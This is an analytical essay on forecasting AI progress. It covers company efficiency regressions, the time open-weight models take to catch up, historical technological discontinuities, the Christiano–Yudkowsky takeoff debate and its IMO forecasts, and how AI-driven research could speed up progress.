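If ideas spread this easily, companies should differ little in how well they use their compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tested this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, after correcting for guessing.

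Their regression divides each model's result into five parts:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

Here *y* is the share of questions answered correctly, and the left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, and the company term measures any lasting advantage of one developer. The remainder covers what is specific to a single model.

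The compute coefficient means that ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that answered 50% of the questions correctly would then answer about 69%. Dividing any other term by 0.789 converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. The period term for the latest models is 0.692, so shared progress was worth

10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

times as much compute as in the first period. The middle period already has a term of 0.702, so the regression finds all of the shared progress between the first two periods and none after that. The total of 7.5 is therefore a poor basis for an annual rate.

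The same conversion gives each company's efficiency relative to small developers. Mertens and colleagues put the largest advantage at about 61 times. Applied to the coefficients in their results, the formula gives the following factors:

| Company | Efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft | about 61× | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
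| xAI | 13× | No |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | Yes |
| Google | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | 5× | Borderline |
| DeepSeek | 2× | No |

The study finds clear evidence of company-specific advantages, but not at the companies whose secrets interest forecasters most. For OpenAI, the rough 95% range is from one fifth to more than 500 times the efficiency of small developers. The largest advantages belong to companies that trained small models very efficiently. These advantages may not be secret, because the company term includes good data and the use of larger models as teachers. The calculation omits the compute used to train a teacher, so a company that distills its own large models looks more efficient than it is.

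Differences between companies matter little at the frontier because models differ far more in compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, scored 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last, scored 84.6%. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. Shared progress contributed a factor of 7.5, and OpenAI's advantage over Meta contributed a factor of about 2. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is the source of the headline range of 80–90%.

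Among smaller models with similar budgets, a 61-fold difference in efficiency can decide which one is better. During the study, the least compute any major developer needed to score about 15% fell by a factor of 50, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally. When small developers are included, it fell by a factor of about 8,000. Models from the same company also differed widely in efficiency. After adjusting for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

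The finding about the frontier rests on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. OpenAI has not disclosed the figure, and the estimate of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP comes from an outside website. It is about 60 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. According to the regression, compute alone should have raised the log-odds by 2.9 between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, but the actual increase was 2.5, even though better methods also contributed. Mertens and colleagues infer that GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, but an inflated compute estimate would also explain the shortfall. If the true figure were a tenth as high, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. The researchers repeated the analysis without any models from that website, and compute remained the main driver.

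Their results also change when they look only at the 61 larger models from major developers. The compute coefficient drops from 0.789 to 0.467, shared progress is a factor of about 50, and compute accounts for 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. Compute is still the largest contribution, but it is less dominant.

A regression of this kind may also attribute gains to compute that came from ideas. Companies with better methods tend to attract more money and buy more chips, the objection Whitfill raised against earlier estimates of algorithmic progress. The regression would also count much of the benefit of a scale-dependent innovation, such as the transformer, as an effect of compute. The result therefore supports the claim that a laboratory needs a great deal of compute to stay at the frontier, but not the claim that compute would have achieved the same without the ideas.

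The data end in March 2025, before agents became the main area of competition. They also exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, because the researchers could not measure the compute these models use while answering. This exclusion removes the best recent example of a method that gave its inventor a lead. With those models included, compute still explains the largest part of frontier progress, but less of it. The study also cannot show whether unpublished research or more compute caused the steep fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

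### How long open-weight models take to catch up

Estimates of catch-up time cover the more recent period. They all compare open-weight models with closed ones, but in different ways:

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models and the frontier | About 3 months, later about 4 |
| AISI | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, reasoning period | o1-preview and the May 2025 version of R1 | 8.5 months |
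| Cloutier and colleagues, agent period | Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent period | GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

Much of the variation comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek took about four months to match o1 in competition mathematics, roughly half as long as on the broader set of reasoning tests that Cloutier and colleagues used. Hacking ability may take longer to match because it requires many different skills in sequence, and open-weight developers may also have put less effort into it.

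Estimates of how long followers take to catch up also depend on the starting point. Cloutier and colleagues begin each period with a model that had just opened a new gap, so they measure the catch-up time after a jump. An estimate for the frontier as a whole also includes periods of slower progress. During much of 2023 and 2024, for example, OpenAI was making GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than more capable, which made it easier for others to catch up.

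Cloutier and colleagues conclude that catch-up time has halved from each period to the next. This would imply about 17 months for the first period, when open models were catching up with GPT-3.5 Turbo. But three periods are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on which model catch-up time is measured from. The latest figure is 6 months if measured from GPT-5.2, which scored higher on their tests than Opus 4.5. That is less than a third below the previous period's 8.5 months.

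They also warn that developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks. A model can therefore match another on benchmarks well before it is as useful in practice. For example, they prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 may score higher on their composite.

A simple calculation shows how followers with much less compute could keep up at this pace. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, increases it fourfold a year, and benefits from a threefold annual improvement in algorithms. Its effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so it reaches the leader's present level after

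ln 10 / ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years,

or 11 months. If distillation makes the follower three times as efficient, it only has to make up a factor of 3.3, which takes about 6 months. These are round figures, but they show that a lag of this length does not require the follower to know everything the leader knows. It also means that a follower could fall behind quickly if it lost access to the leader's outputs or could no longer buy enough chips.

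### What laboratories know before they release

Release dates do not show how long a laboratory had a result before the public saw it. The true lag is

public lag + time the leader held its result − time the follower held its own.

According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in full 218 days before releasing it. Buck and Anders say that OpenAI also kept o1 secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release of o1-preview in September 2024. If DeepSeek held R1's results for one month before publishing them, its lag behind OpenAI in mathematics was 4 + 10 − 1 = 13 months instead of 4. That is probably too high, because the early version of Q* may not have been as capable as o1-preview. Even so, OpenAI's lead in reasoning was clearly longer than the gap between the release dates.

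This delay appears to have shortened. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Anthropic had published test results for Mythos before that release, about a month after it began using the model internally. Outsiders therefore knew what the model could do long before they could use it or train on its outputs.

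Buck and Anders tried to estimate the overall value of inside information by asking how far into the future an outsider would have to see to learn as much that is useful for AI safety as an employee of a frontier laboratory knows today. They guessed about 2.5 months, and employees they asked gave a similar median figure. The outsider in their comparison is unusually well informed, because Buck regularly talks to researchers at the laboratories.

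The 2.5 months do not measure one laboratory's lead over another, because employees know their own company's secrets but learn about its competitors' only when the public does. Buck and Anders also give algorithms little weight because they think most of them hardly affect safety, though a rival would value the same information quite differently. They suspect that open developers' algorithms are further behind than the gap between open and closed models suggests, because distillation has raised the open models' scores.

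When laboratories keep results secret, outsiders may not know that one laboratory is ahead, or that several have made the same discovery. Buck and Anders say that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, though to outsiders the discovery seemed to be DeepMind's alone. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought. If so, OpenAI could not tell which of its ideas other companies lacked.

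They expect competition to keep the information gap small for now, because it forces laboratories to release their leading models before long. That could change if one company pulled clearly ahead, for instance because its models had accelerated its own research. It could then use its best models internally and delay their release, leaving rivals without a public demonstration to aim for or outputs to learn from. A California law, SB 53, already requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks from models they use internally.

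## What the cases imply for forecasting sudden jumps

A laboratory could pull clearly ahead through one sudden advance, or by moving faster than its rivals for a year or more. Forecasters disagree about how likely a sudden advance is, partly because they compare AI with different things, such as ships and bridges, nuclear weapons, or the evolution of human intelligence. Large jumps have occurred in other technologies, but they have been uncommon, and most were in narrow measures. AI has looked similar so far, with abrupt gains on single tasks and steadier progress on broad indices.

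### Jumps in other technologies

The most useful historical data come from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a research group on the future of AI last updated in 2020. The group measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate:

years ahead = (new value − last value) / yearly progress − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only five, so the device is 95 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. These thresholds are much higher than the several years of progress by which AlphaFold 2 barely qualified as a discontinuity. AI Impacts also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible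 continuation of the trend.

They did not choose technologies at random. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about 90 suggestions of possible jumps, partly by offering a bounty and by searching for images of abrupt graphs, and then looked for data. They ended up with 38 trends, in which 63 events had caused 88 jumps of ten years or more. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust:

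| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
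| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Some of these jumps happened because a technology crossed a threshold in something other than what was being measured. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of ships. But aircraft couldn't fly that far until 1919, when they were already about four times as fast as the best liners, so 16 years of gains in speed appeared at once in the record for Atlantic crossings. A model's growing reliability at the single steps of a simulated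 attack can show up just as suddenly.

Sudden jumps can be predictable. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and rockets were improving faster than aircraft. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a forecaster who followed both trends could therefore have expected the 1957 jump in transatlantic speed.

Nuclear weapons were unusual in several ways. They used a newly discovered source of energy, they needed a critical mass of material to work at all, and the United States spent far more on them than anyone had spent on explosives research before. Other jumps seem to have depended more on what people wanted than on what they could build. The Germans built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy and a small payload in return for range. Measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had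 4.6 jumps per trend on average, while all other measures had 0.7. Progress therefore seems smoother in the things people mainly care about.

Progress also tends to speed up after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend line.

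### How far the historical record applies to AI

AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. The results also depend on which curve the researchers extrapolated. They measured the *Great Eastern* against linear or exponential growth, but the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing at an accelerating rate. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

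The averages are hard to convert into a probability for AI. Large robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of a trend and made up 1.4% of new data points. Someone who follows 50 AI benchmarks for two years, each with five new records a year, would expect 0.1 large jumps based on the yearly rate and seven based on the rate per data point. The estimates differ by a factor of 70 because many of the historical trends include centuries with hardly any data.

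Measuring jumps in years of progress also means that a faster-moving field needs a larger improvement to count as having made the same jump. If a technology improves by 1% a year, ten years of progress improves it by about 10%. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, ten years of progress makes them about 59,000 times as efficient. Even the transformer's estimated 725-fold gain over the LSTM, at 2023 compute levels, would equal only six years of progress at that rate.

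Only two of the trends concern AI, and neither had a jump of ten years. The best chess program was at most about four years ahead of trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the boom in deep learning, was a few years ahead, but researchers had only two years of earlier contests to compare it with. AlexNet still mattered a great deal, as did penicillin, which produced no jump in the syphilis measures the group examined.

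### Christiano and the worse version that comes first

Forecasters disagree mainly about "takeoff", the transition from AI with a limited effect on the economy to AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, although it would be much faster than any economic growth so far.

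Christiano argues that a somewhat worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the final version, so someone will build the worse version first. Since a somewhat worse version of an extremely powerful AI would still change the world almost as much, he expects the world to have changed a great deal before the extremely powerful AI arrives. Investors have a reason to fund the intermediate versions, because anyone who could build one six months earlier for half the money would make large profits in the meantime. Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are an exception.

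In a written debate in September 2021, which he and Yudkowsky published as a transcript, Christiano attributed AlphaGo's rise to a large laboratory entering a field in which one programmer could previously hold the record. He put the resulting jump at a few years. By this argument, when many well-funded groups compete, they will already have found the easy improvements, and no newcomer should be able to leap past them.

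This explanation fits Go better than it fits protein structures, where DeepMind finished far ahead of a much larger academic field. Christiano said in the debate that he did not know how large that field was or how much AlphaFold 2 was worth. He could reply that universities spent little on the problem compared with what companies now spend on language models. That would explain the size of DeepMind's lead but would also mean that jumps remain possible in any field that no rich laboratory has tried yet.

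The opposing side often points to chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have had a tiny fraction of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every version of an AI useful, so he expects usefulness to grow more steadily. The finding that single product features jump more often than measures of performance gives this answer some support, though only six of the trends measured the performance of products.

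### Yudkowsky and the missing piece

Yudkowsky agrees that precursors exist but denies that they have a proportionate effect. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not be 95% as capable, and a system that is 95% as capable need not have even 10% of the effect. He suggests that no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also thinks AlphaGo added little to existing AI technology but still broke the trend in Go.

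*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* separates two reasons for expecting a jump. An AI might improve itself, or it might cross a threshold in general ability, like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". Yudkowsky takes human evolution as evidence for such a threshold. In his account, a few genetic changes turned an animal that was good at surviving in Africa into one that could build nuclear reactors, although evolution had never selected for that ability.

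For self-improvement, he uses the analogy of a nuclear chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons is *k* times as large as the one before. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005 if *k* is 0.999, and 1.001¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000 if *k* is 1.001.

A 0.2% change in the design can thus turn a reaction that dies out into an explosion. However, the explosion is sudden only because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation took a week, as a quick round of AI experiments might, a reaction with a *k* of 1.001 would grow by about 5% in a year, and people would have plenty of time to notice. The analogy is strongest for an AI that can improve itself within minutes and weakest for one that needs a new training run each time.

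Christiano expects that if some system can improve itself enormously in a day, a system years earlier could have done so in a month, and the earlier system would have taken off first. Yudkowsky thinks the earlier system may come only hours or weeks before the later one. They disagree about how large a step developers take from one system to the next, and we can't settle that question with evidence from nuclear physics or human evolution.

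Yudkowsky also doubts that smooth curves reveal much. Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the compute needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting to know but not obviously relevant to anything important, because such a curve does not show what a system will be able to do next. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 support him, since the company's chief scientist could not predict which abilities would appear at which loss.

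Yudkowsky's position rules out very little, which is its weakness. During the debate, Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, would quickly reach some revenue below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap within two. Annual doubling from $10 million in 2022 would give $80 million in 2025. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its programming assistant, Claude Code, had reached an annual revenue rate of $1 billion. Christiano's guess was specific enough to test, and it was far too low for the industry as a whole.

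### The Olympiad forecasts

The two men did record forecasts on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the 2025 contest. The IMO is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students try to solve six problems in two days. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano's record of an exchange in November 2021, gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

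The exact terms mattered. The prediction-market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* reproduces a statement in which Christiano had to clarify that he meant an AI built before the contest, not at any time before the end of 2025. His rule counted problem 6 as the hardest, unless problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case it counted problem 3. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. The solution did not count because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics that year.

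In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Neither model solved problem 6. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the company's model worked under the same rules as the students, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. In late November, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that, by the company's account, had also solved five of the problems. The gap between the closed and open results was about four months, the same as between o1 and the Chinese models that matched it in mathematics.

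Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is only weak evidence about the larger dispute. He had given an AI winning gold at least twice the probability that Christiano had, which amounts to one bit of evidence. Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable should afterwards favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano only slightly, by 92 to 84. Christiano thought a gold medal unlikely, and so did Yudkowsky, unless his actual estimate was much higher than the minimum he stated.

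The forecasts were mainly about how fast AI would progress, while the dispute is about whether progress will come in sudden jumps. Someone who expected smooth but very fast progress could have confidently predicted the medal. Christiano had said in advance that a medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner, perhaps raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He did not present it as a test of whether takeoff would be slow.

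How the result came about fits Christiano's picture fairly well. A worse version already existed in 2024, when Google's system solved four of the six problems, which Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* describes as a high baseline. Two competitors then reached gold at the same contest. But the earlier system was specialised and wrote formal proofs, while the 2025 models wrote ordinary mathematical prose. Before the contest, the best general-purpose models could solve only two of six problems on a similar American exam. Wei stressed that OpenAI had not relied on a narrow method, which fits Yudkowsky's view that one general advance can apply to many tasks at once.

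The medal was less informative than it appeared, even as a measure of progress in mathematics. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The models could have been considerably better or worse and still received the same score.

### A new paradigm from a small group

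Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, gives a different argument for expecting a sudden jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that superintelligence will come not from today's language models but from a different method, closer to how the human brain learns. Byrnes thinks a fairly simple general learning method remains to be found, because people learned to do quantum physics and run companies with brains that evolved for neither. He thinks a small group could find it, and he expects it to need little compute compared with current training.

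Byrnes explains the missing precursor more specifically than Yudkowsky does. A language model learns from human-written text, so even a mediocre one picks up some useful knowledge. A system that has to work everything out for itself stays useless until it is quite good at doing so, and by then it is already close to superintelligence. Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research might separate the method's first impressive results from superintelligence. If he is right, a worse version will exist first, as Christiano expects, but hardly anyone will pay attention to it.

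The history of the transformer weakens the reply that somebody would have found such a method by now, because few people in 2017 expected one design for translation to take over most of AI. A better reply is that new methods have usually needed a great deal of compute and engineering to show their full advantage, as AlphaGo Zero's training loop and the transformer did. If the next method is like these, its early results will look modest and large laboratories will have time to adopt it.

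Byrnes can answer that both examples come from the kind of AI he expects to be replaced, and that a child learns from far less data than any language model. The comparison with a child is fair evidence about what is physically possible, but weaker evidence about how quickly people could get a new method to work, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to tune the brain's method.

Byrnes also discusses the objection that language models will discover the new method themselves. In that case, AI would already be accelerating research before the jump, and the laboratories with the best models would be the most likely to make the discovery. AI research agents have not yet found anything of this kind. No trend line can exclude the possibility Byrnes describes, but the AI cases since 2017 contain no example of a small group that turned an obscure idea into a dominant system without a large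 laboratory's resources.

### What a two-point lead is worth

For the methods in use today, the Epoch Capabilities Index offers a rough way to convert a lead into time. Epoch AI puts the recent growth of the top score at 14 to 15 points a year. A lead of 2 points, such as GPT-6 Astra's over Claude Fable 5.1, is then worth

52 × 2 / 15 ≈ 6.9 weeks, or 52 × 2 / 14 ≈ 7.4 weeks.

The conversion gives the time the frontier normally takes to rise by 2 points. It does not measure how long Anthropic took to reach Astra's level, because the two models came out two days apart. A slower competitor would need more time to gain those 2 points, and one with a stronger model almost ready for release would need less.

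Each score is uncertain by nearly five points in either direction, which is much more than the lead. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two scores is uncertain by about 6.7 points in either direction, so Astra could be anywhere from about seven months ahead to about four months behind. The true range is probably narrower, because both models took many of the same tests and some errors will cancel out.

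An index can also hide a very large jump on one task. Suppose an index is the plain average of 50 tests, and each test normally rises by 10 points a year. A new model is exactly on trend in 49 of them and 40 points above trend in the last. It is four years ahead on that test, but its average is only 0.8 points above trend, or about a month of progress. The ECI is not a plain average, but the same thing happens in any broad index. A cybersecurity team that followed only the index would have had little warning of a model like that. Looking only at the one test would also mislead, because it would lead someone to greatly overestimate the model's general ability.

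### Three different forecasts

People who predict a "sudden jump" may mean a jump on one task, a jump in general ability or a lasting lead for one laboratory, and each prediction needs different evidence.

Jumps on single tasks are common enough that forecasters should expect some every year. If each of 50 tests has a 2% chance of a jump in a given year, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%. Predicting which test will jump is much harder. The most useful evidence is partial progress that the official score leaves out, such as the number of steps a model completes or the number of attempts it needs. A jump is also more likely where nobody has yet spent much money, as in Go before DeepMind, or where a laboratory can try thousands of problems at once.

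A jump in general ability would show up in many unrelated tests at once. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher on the ECI than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier, a gain of nearly 16 points a year, which is close to the usual rate. Broad indices therefore showed no jump in September 2026, even though Astra did far better than earlier models on unfamiliar puzzles. The best evidence for a jump is the steep fall in OpenAI's loss, and it would be considerably stronger if other laboratories published comparable figures that fell equally fast.

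Forecasts of a lasting lead depend less on the size of the advance than on how others can catch up. AlphaFold 2 was a bigger jump than o1, yet a university laboratory came close to matching it within eight months because it knew the outline of the method. A one-year lead on the ECI would be 14 to 15 points, nearly the whole gap between GPT-5 and Astra, so it would be easy to recognise in released models. Such a lead is unlikely in general ability because open-weight models catch up in three to nine months. It is more plausible in a narrower field with private data, such as drug design.

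Competition does not always erode a lead quickly, as one of Christiano's predictions shows. In the 2021 debate he predicted that Nvidia would not be able to keep charging about ten times what its chips cost to make, and offered to compare its shares with those of the chip manufacturer TSMC. Over the next four years, Nvidia's shares rose several times as much as TSMC's. Large companies had strong reasons to replace Nvidia's chips, and some designed their own, but customers depended on its software and its access to manufacturing capacity. Laboratories have had more trouble keeping training methods to themselves than Nvidia has had keeping its customers. If future progress depends more on chips, data centres and private data than on methods, leads may last longer.

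### What could weaken the historical pattern

Most of the evidence for short leads comes from models that the public could use. If the best models stay inside a laboratory, outsiders can see a jump where there was none. At 14.5 points a year, a company that releases nothing for nine months and then releases its latest model will appear to gain about 11 points in a day. AI Impacts would not count this as a discontinuity if the whole field had released nothing in that time, because its method subtracts the time since the last data point. But the effect on rivals and customers could be as sudden as that of a real jump. A real jump could also happen without anyone outside the company noticing.

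Forecasters can partly correct for this by asking when a laboratory finished training a model, but they still would not know how much better a successor already in training might be. A commitment to release models regularly therefore makes progress look smoother, and it also gives rivals a chance to keep progress smooth by responding to each release.

If laboratories publish less about their methods, their research will probably diverge. One of them would then be more likely to find something the others lack, but each would also progress more slowly because it would have to repeat work that others had already done. The cases cannot show which effect is larger, since in nearly all of them the followers had papers, open models or a rival's outputs to learn from.

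AI that does AI research could change the pattern most. Christiano included it in his slow takeoff. He imagined a point at which people and AI together make progress twice as fast as people would alone, followed by another doubling after six months and another after three. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the intervals after the first doubling would add up to

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

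Something would interrupt this series before it reached infinite speed, but the example shows how little time a smooth process might leave to respond. Such a process could also turn a short lead into a long one. A laboratory that did research twice as fast as its rivals for a year would extend its lead by a year, measured at the rivals' pace.

Parts of the work that AI cannot speed up would slow this process. Suppose AI makes 80% of a laboratory's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research as a whole then goes

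1 / (0.2 + 0.8 / 10) ≈ 3.6

times as fast. If the 80% took no time at all, the speed-up would still be only fivefold. The remaining 20% might be waiting for large training runs, or deciding which of many promising small results to test at scale. Christiano meant the speed-up in overall output, with such bottlenecks included, so an AI that writes code ten times as fast would not satisfy his condition by itself.

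Evidence from 2026 shows AI speeding up parts of AI research. Agents improved on NanoGPT speedrun recipes by testing and combining known ideas, and OpenAI's chief scientist gives AI some, but not most, of the credit for the company's acceleration that year. Neither example shows that research as a whole has doubled in speed.

The models may still be able to invent new methods. In the same year, models proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Mathematics suits them because a computer can check a finished proof easily and with near certainty. A new training method is much harder to check, since many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. Agents may therefore become very productive at improving code and small models well before they can reliably find an advance as important as the transformer.

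Christiano allowed that, on his own assumptions, AI research could still produce a sudden takeoff in one case. If laboratories refused to use capable AI for research, or could not, and then started all at once, years of unused ability would take effect together. The widespread use of coding agents in 2026 makes this less likely for ordinary research. It remains possible for work that laboratories reserve for people, such as deciding which large training runs to start.
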